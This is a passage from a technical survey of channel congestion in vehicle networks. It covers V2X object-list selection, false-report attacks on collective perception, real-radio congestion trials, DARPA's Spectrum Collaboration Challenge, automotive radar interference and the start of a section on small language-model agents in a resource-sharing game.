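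Todisco and colleagues tested one version using objects recorded by a car in Palo Alto. Each simulated car sent up to 400 bytes five times a second, enough for 20 objects in most messages but only 8 in those with a full certificate. An object's score fell steadily with its distance from the sender and reached zero at 50 metres. Nearby receivers got less total value than when cars sent everything ten times a second, but the total fell less for receivers farther away.

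This result depends heavily on the score used. Thandavarayan and colleagues (2019) cite a study that reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that cars should prioritize objects near the edge of their sensors' range. Todisco and colleagues' score also gives full credit for every delivered report, even if nine other cars have already told the receiver about the same pedestrian.

Lyu, Schiegg and colleagues compared two ways of using such scores in *Quality over Quantity* (July 2026). In the first, which ETSI has studied, each station (a car or roadside unit) ranks its objects by value and adds them to its message until it uses up its byte budget. All stations get the same budget, so one with little worth reporting can fill its message with unimportant objects while another leaves out valuable ones.

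In the second method, a station sends every object whose value reaches a threshold θ. It compares the size of everything it has detected with its budget. If that ratio is ρ, the station updates the threshold every tenth of a second:

θ(t) = (1 − α)θ(t − 1) + β(ρ − 1),

with limits on the size of each change and on θ itself. Here α and β are constants that control how quickly the threshold adapts. When a station has detected more than fits, ρ is above 1, which pushes the threshold up. When there is room to spare, the threshold falls.

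The researchers tested both methods with 5, 10 and 15 stations. In one set of tests, all stations were alike, each detecting about 10 objects with an average value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, the stations were a mix of three types, which detected about 5, 10 or 18 objects with average values set at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows how much of the total value of all detected objects the stations sent.

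| Stations | Ranking within a budget | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 alike | 11.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 alike | 14.6% | 28.1% |
| 15 alike | 15.5% | 32.4% |
| 5 unlike | 10.1% | 23.9% |
| 10 unlike | 10.8% | 30.1% |
| 15 unlike | 10.7% | 32.0% |

With 15 stations that differed from one another, the threshold tripled the value sent, while both methods kept the busy ratio near its target. But the threshold also doubled the value with 15 identical stations, where unequal needs cannot be the main reason for the gain. Part of the gain may come from sending fewer headers, since each message in this model has 127 bytes of fixed content, while an object takes about 8.5 bytes. A station with nothing above its threshold sends no message, which leaves room for others to send longer lists of objects.

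The simulator creates congestion by adding up the bytes from all stations and multiplying the total by a scaling factor. It does not model radio reception, so no message collides or fades, and everything sent counts as delivered. On a channel with fixed capacity, the share of value sent should fall as stations are added, but here it rises or stays about the same. The amount of congestion probably differs between rows, so only the two methods within a row are directly comparable.

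The values are also assumptions, which the simulator draws at random for each message, so an object could be vital in one message and nearly worthless a tenth of a second later. On a real road, several cars would also see the same pedestrian, and if information about her were valuable, it might pass every car's threshold and they would all send it. The test gives good reason to let some stations send more than others, but it doesn't show how much this would improve what drivers or automated cars know.

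### Learned selection of sensor data

In learned cooperative perception, cars share more than lists of objects. A neural network converts camera or laser data into a grid of numerical features that describe what may be in each part of the scene. A second car can combine these features with its own, which may reveal an object that neither car could identify alone. Sending the full grid takes a lot of bandwidth, so the network also has to select the most important parts to send.

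The survey describes one such system, Where2comm, by Hu and colleagues. Each car uses its own sensors and what others have shared to map how confident it is about different parts of the scene. It then sends features from the few areas where it is confident of having found something useful, and a map of the areas where it needs more information. Across several datasets, this increased average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by 25.81% while sending less data.

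A saving in data per message does not show how many cars can share a channel. If each car sent a compressed grid of 20 kilobytes ten times a second, it would use 1.6 megabits per second, so four cars would overload a 6-megabit-per-second channel even if they took perfect turns. The survey's table of measurements lists Where2comm under bandwidth, but not under busy ratio, packet delivery, packet loss or delay. Of the five studies it lists under mean average precision, only one also measured the busy ratio. Most of these studies did not measure what happens when many cars compete to send, though they are a small sample of work on learned perception because the survey concentrates on reducing repetition.

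Learning can also help cars choose which objects to include in an ordinary object list. Thandavarayan and colleagues (2023) cite a study in which a neural network learned by trial and error which detected objects were useful to others. The network reduced the channel load and improved perception.

### False reports

Repetition can expose false reports, a benefit that channel measurements do not capture. *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2021) identifies 16 possible attacks using CPMs and rates two as high risk, six as medium and eight as low. In one example, an attacker warns of emergency braking and reports a stationary car ahead that does not exist. The receiving car's own sensors contradict the report, and the conflict puts the car into a fail-safe mode. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because the attacker has a valid certificate.

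Most of the defences that Ansari and colleagues suggest need overlapping information from honest cars nearby or from extra sensors. If an object is within view of two cars and only one reports it, either that car has invented it or the other has left it out. Redundancy rules weaken this test, since a car that reports nothing may see nothing there or may be skipping an object that has already been reported.

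The settings that save the most capacity make the problem worse. According to the survey, the frequency rule in Delooz and colleagues' simulations saved the most when a single report was enough to stop all other vehicles from reporting the same object, and awareness stayed the same. But that leaves no second report to compare with the first. The confidence rule might even help an attacker, who could report a real pedestrian slightly out of position, claim high confidence, and so stop honest cars from correcting the error.

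Ansari and colleagues propose some checks that a receiver can make without a second observer. It can reject an object that lies outside the range of the sensors listed in the message. An attacker could get around this by claiming that a 100-metre sensor reaches 200 metres, so they suggest including each car's sensor capabilities in its security certificate. That would expose the false range but not an invented object close to the attacker.

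Delooz and colleagues suggest that a car start filtering only when its allotted capacity is too small for the CPMs it would otherwise send, so that repetition is kept when there is capacity for it. If all cars instead started filtering above a fixed channel busy ratio, the load could oscillate, as it does under reactive congestion control. In simulations of a mid-size German city, Delooz, Festag and colleagues combined redundancy rules with filtering that responds to congestion, which gave better control of both repetition and channel use. Even so, cars would have the fewest independent reports in heavy traffic, where a false report could affect the most vehicles.

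The 2023 European standard includes an option that might preserve some confirmation even then. It lowers an object's value if other cars have reported it from a similar angle, so a car that sees the pedestrian from the opposite side would still have reason to report her. According to the 2025 survey, nobody had yet tested how this option affects the channel.

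## Tests with real radios

Real radios can differ from simulated ones, which do only what their code specifies. The installer may have had to shift the antenna to make room for a sunroof, the processor may need time to prepare each message, and the clock can drift when the car loses its satellite signal. Cellular V2X radios rely on that clock to keep their time slots aligned.

*C-V2X Performance Assessment Project* (2019), by the carmakers' consortium Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners (CAMP), tested 4G vehicle radios on the bench and in Ford, GM, Hyundai-Kia and Nissan cars. On the bench, 95% of 200-byte messages arrived within about 30 milliseconds. On a test track, two cars with a clear view of each other lost fewer than 10% of messages at distances up to 1,070 metres, but with lorries between them the limit fell to 220 metres. In ordinary traffic in Michigan, a car following another lost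 3 of 59,119 messages. The radios worked almost perfectly at short range with few others transmitting, which makes it easier to attribute heavy losses to congestion when many radios are transmitting.

Assembling enough radios for a congestion test is difficult. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT, 2022) described testing wireless systems at full scale and high speed as "challenging and unique". Every unit needs power, a satellite receiver and someone to set it up, and a single congestion test with 50 devices produces roughly 50 gigabytes of logs, according to Qualcomm's *C-V2X Congestion Control Study* (2020). The 298 Wi-Fi radios that Kaul and colleagues ran in one room outnumber the devices in any of the vehicle trials below, but they were stationary.

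### Fifty radios posing as 250 cars

Testers simulate a crowd of radios by making each device send more often. Without congestion control, a car in these trials sends a message every 100 milliseconds, so a device that sends every 20 milliseconds loads the channel as much as five cars. CAMP placed 50 of these devices, called pods, along a test track in Fowlerville, Michigan. Eight cars and two roadside units brought the total to 60 radios, which could load the channel as much as 260 radios sending every 100 milliseconds.

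Each transmission occupied two of the channel's ten subchannels for one millisecond, so the 20 MHz channel could carry 500 transmissions in 100 milliseconds. Every radio sent each message twice for reliability. At the highest setting, the pods made 500 transmissions per 100 milliseconds and the other ten radios made 20, for a load of 104% of capacity. The two lower settings produced loads of 24% and 44%.

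A pod imitates five cars imperfectly. Its five messages cannot collide with each other, because one radio sends them in turn. With 50 pods this hardly matters, since each message can still collide with 245 others instead of 249. The five imaginary cars also share one antenna and one set of reserved slots, which matters more. If a lorry blocks the pod's signal, the messages from all five are lost together, and if two pods reserve the same slots, messages from ten imaginary cars collide at once.

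CAMP also had to adjust the American congestion rule, which makes a car send messages less often once it has more than 25 neighbours within 100 metres. The rule would have counted each pod as only one neighbour, so CAMP lowered the limit to 5 at the highest setting.

### Congestion control on the test track

CAMP drove four cars in a line past the pods with congestion control on and off. The table shows the results at the highest load. Loss is the highest rate at any distance up to 300 metres. Age is the 95th percentile of the age of the receiver's information, again at the worst distance.

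| Pods spread over | Speed | Lost, control off | Age, control off | Lost, control on | Age, control on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 m | 32 km/h | 30% | 1.1 s | under 10% | 0.4 s |
| 600 m | 32 km/h | 70% | 2.1 s | under 10% | 0.9 s |
| 600 m | 129 km/h | 40% | 1.5 s | 10% | 0.6 s |
| 300 m | 32 km/h | 77% | 3 s | 10% | 1 s |
| 300 m | 129 km/h | 80% | 4 s | 10% | 1 s |

With the pods packed into 300 metres, the rule made cars send about every half second instead of every tenth of a second. This hardly changed how many messages arrived at the distance where reception was worst. A receiver there got about two messages a second without control (20% of ten) and 1.8 with it (90% of two). But the messages arrived much more evenly with control, so the age of the latest message fell from 4 seconds to 1. A car at 129 km/h travels 143 metres in 4 seconds and 36 metres in 1.

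Faster cars lost fewer messages when the pods covered 600 metres. CAMP notes that the radios used a more robust transmission mode at 129 km/h, which could explain this. In another test, a car braked hard from 89 km/h beside the pods while the testers counted the messages that other cars received and missed. This test was closer to a real emergency, but the trials did not measure whether a driver would have had enough warning.

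Qualcomm makes the radio chips and had a commercial interest in the outcome. It also supplied the evaluation units. Its study *C-V2X performance under congested conditions* calls CAMP's work independent but lists Qualcomm among the participants in CAMP's tests.

Qualcomm had already run a similar test in a stadium car park in San Diego, with 50 devices simulating 250 cars. Qualcomm reports that congestion control cut the channel busy ratio from 87% to about 24%, and losses between the test cars from 4 or 5% to less than 1%. These losses are far lower than CAMP's, partly because they are not worst-case figures. The closest comparison is the worst loss with control on, which was below 5% in Qualcomm's tests and about 10% in CAMP's.

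Qualcomm also emphasizes that receivers missed at most three messages in a row when control was on. But at the highest load, its cars sent a message only every 0.6 seconds, so three losses in a row would leave 2.4 seconds between updates.

Qualcomm argues that testers should judge the system by tracking error instead of age, because old information does little harm while a car moves predictably. That is a fair point, but the extra message that the American rule triggers when a car moves unpredictably can also get lost. Qualcomm says congestion control might raise the age to 0.6 seconds, whereas CAMP measured up to 1 second with congestion control on. Reporting both tracking error and age would be better than choosing one.

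### Wi-Fi-based radios in the laboratory

A few Wi-Fi-based radios can fill a channel. In *Experimental Study on Channel Congestion using IEEE 802.11p Communication System*, Mori, Shagdar and colleagues (2013) set up one to ten senders with packets of 200 to 1,100 bytes. Ten radios each sending 1,100 bytes every 20 milliseconds produce 4.4 megabits per second, nearly three quarters of the raw capacity at the 6-megabit setting.

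The paper also calculates how many messages avoid a collision when every radio always has something to send. In its formula, a sender transmits with probability 1/(CW + 1), where CW is the upper limit of the random countdown before sending. With ten radios and a limit of 15, 56% of messages avoid a collision. The most urgent messages use a limit of 3 so that they go out sooner, but if all ten radios send urgent messages at once, only about 8% get through. Priority on this channel therefore works only if few other messages have the same priority.

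*A Real-Hardware Multi-Instance Evaluation of ETSI DCC* (Gasco, Perrone and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the full European congestion-control software on nine units. Eight of them ran three copies each to simulate 24 cars, replaying position and sensor data from a drive on the A4 motorway near Turin. The simulated cars sent both awareness messages and lists of detected objects. This was more realistic than an earlier test described in the paper, in which two Raspberry Pi computers imitated about 20 vehicles by sending a message every 5 milliseconds.

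The ninth unit sent unrelated data at a steadily rising rate until the channel was busy about 95% of the time. Congestion control noticeably reduced the load only when the channel was busy more than about 50% of the time. The reactive algorithm was unstable around the steps in its table, as it had been in simulations. The adaptive algorithm kept its intervals steady and discarded fewer messages over most of the range, though the reactive one discarded fewer between 60% and 70%.

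Sharing load measurements between neighbours did not stabilize the reactive algorithm. This is a weak test of sharing because all nine units were in one room, where they sensed nearly the same channel and there were no hidden senders. Gasco and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of transmitted messages collided except at very high loads, but they counted a collision only if no receiver got the message, so a message that reached one car and missed the other 22 would count as a success.

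The ninth unit did not follow the congestion rules. As it sent more, the 24 imitation cars sent less and left it most of the channel. The software did what the standard requires, but this gives a larger share of the channel to any sender that ignores the standard.

### DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

From 2016 to 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a contest between radio networks that had to share a band without a regulator dividing it up. Each team built its network separately. Slides titled *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2018) describe the task as "coordination without co-design".

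The contest took place on Colosseum, an emulator with 128 real software-defined radios, whose signal processing runs largely in software. *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), an Air Force Research Laboratory report by the third-placed team, Zylinium, explains that cables connected the radios to equipment that imitated the path between every pair, including distance and obstacles. Because the signals did not travel through open air, DARPA could repeat a match under the same conditions.

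Five teams played in each match, with ten radios per team. Every team had to deliver a set of data flows, such as a voice call or a file, each with its own speed and delay requirements and its own value in points. The teams' networks could also exchange information over a separate, slow channel. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020) says that the networks reported their spectrum use, location and transmission power, which let others estimate interference. *Non-Uniform Time-Step Deep Q-Network for Carrier-Sense Multiple Access in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks* (2019) points out that they did not share their rules for deciding when to send.

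The referee scored each match second by second. A flow earned points only after meeting its requirements for a set number of seconds in a row, and one bad second restarted the count. If the required number were ten, a brief burst of interference that spoiled a single second would make the flow miss eleven seconds of points.

The scoring rule also tied each team's reward to the others' success. Let s_i be the points that team i earned in a given second, and θ a threshold. Its score for that second was

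- s_i, if every team earned at least θ;
- the lowest s_j of any team, if at least one fell short.

Suppose the threshold is 15 and five teams earn 30, 28, 25, 20 and 5. All five score 5. If the leader gives up capacity worth 8 points and this lifts the weakest team to 15, the leader's score rises from 5 to 22. The rule makes a team bear part of the harm it does to others, but only while someone is below the threshold. Once everyone has reached it, a team gains by taking whatever it can. The rule also requires a referee who can see everyone's results, and it would penalize four teams with good networks if the fifth team's radios broke down.

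For the last round, the organizers changed the scoring so that only a team's rank in each match counted. According to Zylinium, a team that jammed all the others would at worst cause a draw, while a considerate team that scored less than its rivals would fall behind. Zylinium blamed its third place mainly on realizing too late how aggressively the others would use the band. Its radio could switch between restraint and aggression, but how much aggression helped depended on the radios that other teams had built. The final also had different obstacles and only the five best teams, so the change in scoring was not a controlled experiment. Still, it illustrates how easily new incentives can undo cooperation between agents that had good reason to help each other a round earlier.

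DARPA (2019) announced that GatorWings, a team from the University of Florida, had won by one point. GatorWings used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Zylinium combined hand-written expert rules with optimization. The narrow result is weak evidence of which approach is better, especially since RCR Wireless' *DARPA’s Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* reports that GatorWings had twice nearly been eliminated.

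One scenario, called the trash compactor, tested congestion by shrinking the band from 20 MHz to 10 and then 5 while the traffic stayed about the same. DARPA's programme manager, Paul Tilghman, said the competitors fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as static or coarse sharing allows. RCR Wireless reported that at an earlier event the organizers first gave each finalist a fixed 5 MHz as a baseline.

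Flexible sharing would plausibly win such a comparison, because a fixed allocation wastes any capacity its owner does not need at that moment. The size of the gain depends on the traffic. If all five networks were constantly busy, there would be little idle capacity to lend, and the gain would have to come from reusing frequencies in different places. In announcing the result, DARPA also said that sharing in the contest beat static allocation, but it gave no figure. The 3.5 figure is therefore better read as an organizer's summary of its own scenarios than as a forecast for ordinary radio bands.

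Researchers kept using the emulator after the contest. For example, *ChARM* (2022) used it to collect data on 4G and Wi-Fi networks sharing spectrum, with two radios for each network and a fifth to record. That setup captures interference between two technologies, but not the strategic problem Zylinium faced with four rival teams.

### Measurements against simulations

Many simple models assume that each message succeeds or fails independently, and the vehicle trials can be used to check this. If a car sends ten messages a second and 80% fail at random, a receiver's information should be more than about 1.4 seconds old only 5% of the time. In CAMP's worst case, this 95th-percentile age was 4 seconds. With 30% losses it should have been about 0.3 seconds, but CAMP measured 1.1. The comparison is rough, because the worst loss and the worst age may come from different distances, but in every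 uncontrolled run in the table the measured age was higher than independent losses would produce.

Real losses evidently came in runs. Obstacles would produce this pattern, and so would repeated collisions between messages from cars that had reserved the same slots. In one of CAMP's drives in ordinary traffic, a car lost 1,072 of 87,987 large messages, which the testers attributed to a short break in the link, probably caused by an obstacle. Qualcomm (2021) dismissed long gaps in some simulations of cellular V2X as artefacts of assumptions about vehicle positions, sending intervals or the standard's muting mechanism. CAMP's results suggest that long gaps also occur with real radios, although with congestion control on, the ages were much closer to what independent losses would produce.

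Government tests provide a check from outside the industry. USDOT's *Test Plan and Test Procedures Summary* (2021) sets out tests of 4G radios at high and varying speeds, with buildings, foliage and other vehicles in the way. USDOT's *LTE-V2X Analysis* provides data from the field tests but lists the department's summary of its observations as still to come.

*Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance in Congested Highway Vehicular* (Yılmaz, 2025) compares message losses in the department's 2021 and 2022 field tests with those in a simulator. The stationary background devices sent messages every 100 milliseconds, sent them every 600 milliseconds, or followed congestion control. The simulated losses stayed within the field tests' 95% confidence intervals at 600 milliseconds and under congestion control, but sometimes fell outside them at 100 milliseconds, where the load was heaviest.

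This supports using the simulator for channels that congestion control keeps from overloading, but its results for other channels need more caution. Yılmaz then simulated 1,500 devices with congestion control. This reasonably extends a case in which the simulator had matched the measurements, but that many devices could still behave differently on a real road.

The field tests may also have been easier than real traffic. USDOT's preliminary simulations showed that the background devices needed time to settle into their reserved slots before a test run began. On a busy road, cars keep entering and leaving range, so the devices may never settle in the same way.

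## Interference between vehicle radars

When V2X messages collide, a receiving car misses an update about another vehicle. Its own radar may still detect that vehicle, but radars also share a band, mostly between 76 and 81 GHz, and interference can hide a real vehicle or make the radar detect one that does not exist. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025) lists automatic emergency braking, pedestrian protection and adaptive cruise control among the functions at risk.

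A typical car radar transmits chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. One test radar at General Motors raises its frequency by 26 MHz per microsecond for about 19 microseconds. The echo from a car 60 metres ahead returns after 0.4 microseconds, when the outgoing signal is already 10.4 MHz higher. The receiver mixes the two signals and measures the difference,

f = 2SR/c,

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises, R is the distance and c is the speed of light.

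To measure speed, the radar repeats the chirp, in this case 512 times at intervals of 27.4 microseconds. If the gap to the car ahead is closing at 10 metres per second, it shrinks by 0.27 millimetres between chirps, and the round trip shrinks by twice that. The wavelength is 3.9 millimetres, so the echo's phase shifts by about 50 degrees from one chirp to the next. The radar calculates the closing speed from this shift.

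A radar's receiver can pick up another radar's chirp. If the two chirps rise in frequency at different rates, the difference between their frequencies keeps changing, and the receiver spreads the foreign signal over many distances as noise that hides weak echoes. If the rates are equal and the timing is right, the difference stays constant, as it would for an echo, and the radar detects a false object, which engineers call a ghost. For example, a matching chirp that arrives 0.5 microseconds after the radar starts its own looks like an object 75 metres away.

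An interfering chirp also causes more noise when its frequency rises at a rate similar to the test radar's. If the test radar's receiver keeps signals within 25 MHz of its own chirp, an interfering chirp rising at 10 MHz per microsecond stays in that range for about 3 microseconds. One rising at 30 MHz per microsecond, closer to the test radar's own rate, can stay in range for 12.5 microseconds, which is most of the duration of the radar's own chirp.

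### Direct signals and echoes

A direct signal spreads out once, so its power falls with the square of the distance. An echo spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so its power falls with the fourth power. Buller, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Radar Congestion Study*, give the formulas for both. For two identical radars with transmission power P, antenna gain G and wavelength λ,

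echo = PG²λ²σ / ((4π)³R⁴)

direct signal = PG²λ² / ((4π)²D²),

where σ is the target's effective reflecting area, R is the distance to the target and D is the distance to the other radar. The direct signal is therefore 4πR⁴/(σD²) times as strong as the echo.

Suppose a radar's target is a car 100 metres ahead with a reflecting area of 10 square metres, and an oncoming car with the same radar is also 100 metres away. The signal arriving directly from the oncoming car's radar is about 12,600 times as strong as the target's echo. At 200 metres, it would still be about 3,100 times as strong. With nothing in between, the oncoming car would have to be 11 kilometres away for the two signals to be equally strong.

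Signal processing offsets much of this disadvantage. The long-range radar in the study sorts the signal it receives into 200 distance bins. The echo falls into one bin while noise-like interference spreads over all of them, which reduces the ratio of interference to echo from 12,600 to 63. Two radars also overlap only part of the time and in part of the band. If the overlap is a tenth, the average ratio falls to about 6, which is still enough to hide the target.

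### The Radar Congestion Study

The US road-safety agency NHTSA published the study in 2018. Buller and colleagues simulated generic radars with specifications that engineers from Delphi and Bosch had judged reasonable. They measured the distance at which a car started tracking the vehicle ahead without losing it before a collision. In the scenarios with oncoming or passing traffic, the other cars were 15 metres apart on average, and all had radars. The table gives the tracking distance as a percentage of the distance without interference.

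| Situation | Radar affected | Using 76–77 GHz | Using 76–81 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic | Long-range | 11% | 16% |
| Oncoming traffic | Mid-range | 33% | 44% |
| Cars passing in the same direction | Long-range | 100% | 100% |
| Cars passing in the same direction | Mid-range | 88% | 94% |
| Backing out of a parking space near long-range radars | Short-range | 25% | 41% |

Without interference, the long-range radar started tracking at almost 200 metres, so 11% of that range is about 22 metres. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the car would reach the target in roughly one second instead of ten. Cars passing in the same direction did much less harm because their signals reached the radar only after bouncing off the target.

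Five times as much spectrum increased the tracking distance in oncoming traffic only from 11% to 16%. This follows from the fourth-power law, under which cutting interference to a fifth multiplies the range by the fourth root of five, or about 1.5.

Buller and colleagues also calculated the interference when a long-range radar points directly at a rear-facing radar on the car in front, such as one monitoring a blind spot. The interference was 52 decibels above the echo from a car 35 metres away, or about 160,000 times as strong.

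These estimates are for radars without special countermeasures, and the model assumed that signals travelled through free space. It also treated all interference as noise, so it could not produce ghost targets. The study is more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for predicting how often radars fail in them.

### Newer measurements and traffic models

General Motors has since tested real radars against as many as 30 others. Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026) report in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* that 15 interfering radars raised one radar's noise floor by 6.5 decibels outdoors, which shortens its range by 31%. Their simulation agreed with the measurements to within 1.5 decibels. They used weak interfering radars, placed 5 to 15 metres away, to imitate long-range radars at 55 to 165 metres.

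A second radar did worse in a field test, where 30 interferers cut its maximum range from 200 metres to 80. A target at 180 metres became undetectable once 12 interferers were on. By the fourth-power law, the drop from 200 metres to 80 corresponds to a loss of about 16 decibels in signal-to-noise ratio, whereas 30 interferers in an indoor chamber had lowered the same radar's ratio by only about 4 decibels. One likely reason is that ten of the outdoor interferers used chirps similar to the radar's own, and the signal quality dropped sharply when the engineers switched those on.

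The same interference can cause different errors depending on the radar's software. In the chamber, a radar with a fixed detection threshold reported many false objects, which might make a car brake unnecessarily. Another radar raised its threshold as the noise rose. This avoided the false objects but made it miss real objects with weak reflections, so a car using it might brake too late.

Longman and colleagues used the simulation to estimate how radar detection changes as more cars carry radars. They placed 49, 143 or 334 vehicles on a six-lane highway with concrete walls and gave each equipped vehicle one, three or seven radars. In the lightest traffic, the radar under test detected its target more than 95% of the time. In denser traffic with a high share of equipped vehicles, it did so less than 20% of the time.

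Interference was worse at medium traffic density than at the highest density, because vehicles in the densest traffic blocked each other's signals. Only 23 of the 334 vehicles in the densest traffic had a clear line of sight to the test radar, compared with 33 of 143 at medium density. But 31 of the 49 vehicles in light traffic did too, so the number of visible vehicles does not fully explain the differences in interference. The visible vehicles in light traffic were probably further away on average.

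In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) simulated highway traffic in which every car had radar. For front radars, denser traffic reduced the number of direct interferers but increased the total, which includes reflections. For corner radars, both numbers rose with density. At 150 vehicles per kilometre, a front radar could have more than 20 potential interferers. The model uses frequencies around 140 GHz, which the industry is considering for future radars, so its numbers do not apply directly to the band used today.

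### Remedies when every car uses them

A remedy that helps one car may achieve nothing once every car uses it. Raising radar power is one example. Bazzi and colleagues point out that lowering it does not help either if every car does so, because echoes weaken along with the interference. The table lists some more promising methods.

| Remedy | Estimated or simulated effect | If every car adopts it |
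|---|---|---|
| Random pauses between chirps | Negligible gain in Longman and colleagues' simulation | Breaks up ghosts but leaves the noise |
| Repairing damaged samples | 3 to 20 decibels, according to Buller and colleagues | Still works, as long as enough samples are clean |
| Different polarizations | Up to about 15 decibels | Still helps, but reflections and bumpers can rotate the signal |
| Separate bands for front and rear radars | 60 to 80 decibels between the two groups, according to Buller and colleagues | Needs wide adoption, and each group has less spectrum |
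| Synchronized time-frequency coding | Best of the four methods Longman and colleagues tested | Needs wide adoption and a shared clock |

Random pauses may have done little in the simulation because the radars already had varied chirps, which rarely produce lasting ghosts. The pauses could help more among identical radars. Time-frequency coding gives radars separate combinations of time and frequency, using satellite signals to synchronize their clocks. It kept detection rates high even when most cars had radar, but manufacturers would have to agree on a common scheme.

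Radars can change frequency at random without coordinating with each other. They can do this once per frame (a burst of up to a few thousand chirps) or once per chirp. Suppose interference damages 15% of chirps on average, a frame is useless if at least 5% of its chirps are damaged, and the radar fails when it loses three frames in a row. If the radar changes frequency once per frame, perhaps 15% of frames are ruined and the rest are clean, so the probability of losing three in a row is 0.15³, or about one in 300. If it changes frequency with every chirp, about 15% of the chirps in nearly every frame are damaged, so the radar fails almost all the time.

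With more spectrum, changing frequency with every chirp becomes the better method. If only 2% of chirps are damaged, a radar that does this almost never loses a frame, while one that changes frequency with every frame still loses 2% of them. Bazzi and colleagues found this reversal in simulations, but both methods lost three frames in a row well over half the time when there was less than 1.5 GHz of spectrum and more than 20 potential interferers. Radars that change frequency with every chirp are also still difficult to build.

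They also tested choosing the band by compass direction, so that oncoming cars would use different frequencies. This reduced the number of interferers but halved the spectrum available to each car, and it usually did more harm than good. Cutting the time that front radars were active from 50% to 25% made failures about ten times rarer. This works best if every car does it, but a car that kept transmitting half the time would benefit from its neighbours transmitting less, as in the random-access games described earlier.

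Radars could also change frequency only when they detect a problem. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) simulates two such methods, with every car using the same one. In the first, a radar listens between frames and changes frequency if it finds interference. In the second, it counts damaged chirps and changes frequency only if there are too many. The second method is possible because a radar, unlike a V2X radio, receives while it transmits.

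For front radars, counting damage worked best when spectrum was scarce, since radars moved within the spectrum only when they had to. Listening worked better with more spectrum, and random changes with every chirp were best only when spectrum was very plentiful. However, front radars in the simulation transmit half the time, so a listening radar would fail to detect another on exactly the same cycle, because the other would be silent whenever the first one listened.

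Interference was harder to avoid for corner radars. Their chirps cover 1.5 GHz, so only three fit side by side in a 5 GHz band such as 76 to 81 GHz. Listening worked better than random frame-by-frame changes only when more than 6 GHz of spectrum was available. All radars of each type had identical settings, so the results could differ for mixed traffic.

More spectrum would help most of these methods. Miccoli and colleagues cite a European Commission decision of April 2026 that harmonizes spectrum between 116 and 260 GHz for radar and similar uses. One author of both studies works for the chipmaker NXP, which may have a commercial interest in new radar bands.

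Cars could also agree on frequencies and times through V2X messages, or a central service could assign them. Bazzi and colleagues think this coordination might reduce interference significantly, but they did not test it because it needs a common channel and protocol. Coordination would also make radar depend on a channel that can become congested.

Fixed roadside radars are easier to regulate. Report 262 by the ECC, a committee of European radio regulators, suggests leaving car radars undisturbed for at least 240 of every 250 milliseconds. One roadside radar can meet that limit, but 25 taking turns for 10 milliseconds each would leave no undisturbed time.

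### One signal for sensing and messages

Some proposed systems would use the same band and equipment for radar and communication. If they divide their time between the two, better sensing leaves less time for messages. A radar that observes for a time T can distinguish speeds that differ by λ/(2T), where λ is the wavelength. At 77 GHz, it needs about 10 milliseconds to separate objects whose speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second, and about 20 milliseconds if they differ by 0.1 metres per second.

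Suppose the system takes 20 such measurements a second and could carry 100 megabits per second if it only sent messages. With 10-millisecond measurements, sensing takes 20% of the time and leaves 80 megabits per second. Doubling the precision reduces that to 60, and doubling it again reduces it to 20. A system can avoid splitting its time by using echoes of the message signal itself, but then it has to compromise on the signal's shape, because radar works best with a predictable signal, which carries no new data.

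### Lidar

A lidar measures distance with laser light, usually by timing how long a pulse takes to return. If a pulse from another lidar arrives first, it can register as a false point. This should happen less often than with radar, because lidar beams are narrow and the receiver often looks in only one small direction at a time. A stray pulse would also tend to produce an isolated point, which software can discard more easily than a persistent ghost. Giving each lidar's pulses a distinctive code can also help. These reasons do not establish how often lidars interfere in dense traffic.

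### What remains unmeasured

The largest of these experiments used 30 interfering radars, and the results for hundreds of cars come from simulations. Tests with many moving cars from different manufacturers would show how often chirps match closely enough to create ghosts. When Buller and colleagues interviewed nine carmakers and suppliers in 2017, the companies reported only limited testing, typically with two radars, and carmakers largely relied on their suppliers for it.

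The studies also stop at detection or tracking, and a camera might still see a car that the radar has missed.

These simulations and tests cannot show whether radar interference has ever caused a crash. Bazzi and colleagues describe interference as "not critical today", which is a judgement about the current situation rather than a finding from crash records. Investigators could easily overlook interference. One of the General Motors test radars recorded raw samples in which interference was visible, but the other two output only finished detections. From detections alone, it would be hard to tell whether interference had hidden a vehicle or its echo had been too weak.

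## Experiments with language-model agents competing for capacity

The radios and radars in most of the earlier experiments follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. An agent built on a language model instead reads a prompt, which is a written description of its situation, and decides what to do. No specification describes how it will share a resource, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

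Many of these experiments are versions of the bar problem described earlier. In each round, N agents decide at the same time whether to use a resource that can serve C of them. They cannot talk to each other, and they see only how many agents used the resource in recent rounds. If at most C agents use it, those agents win the round. Otherwise, the resource is overloaded and the agents that stayed away win.

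### Seven small models

Seven agents played this game in Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (March 2026), with C ranging from 1 to 6. They ran on six open models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, and two agents shared a model. The largest has 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), which is tiny by current standards. Each decision takes three steps:

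1. The model receives recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gives a probability for each possible next digit.
2. A separate program, which knows C, adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, q, is the forecast chance that there will be room.
3. The program lets the agent use the resource with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p is the agent's disposition.

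An agent with p = 1 follows its forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If the forecast chance that the resource has room is 0.2, the first agent uses it 20% of the time and the second uses it 80% of the time.

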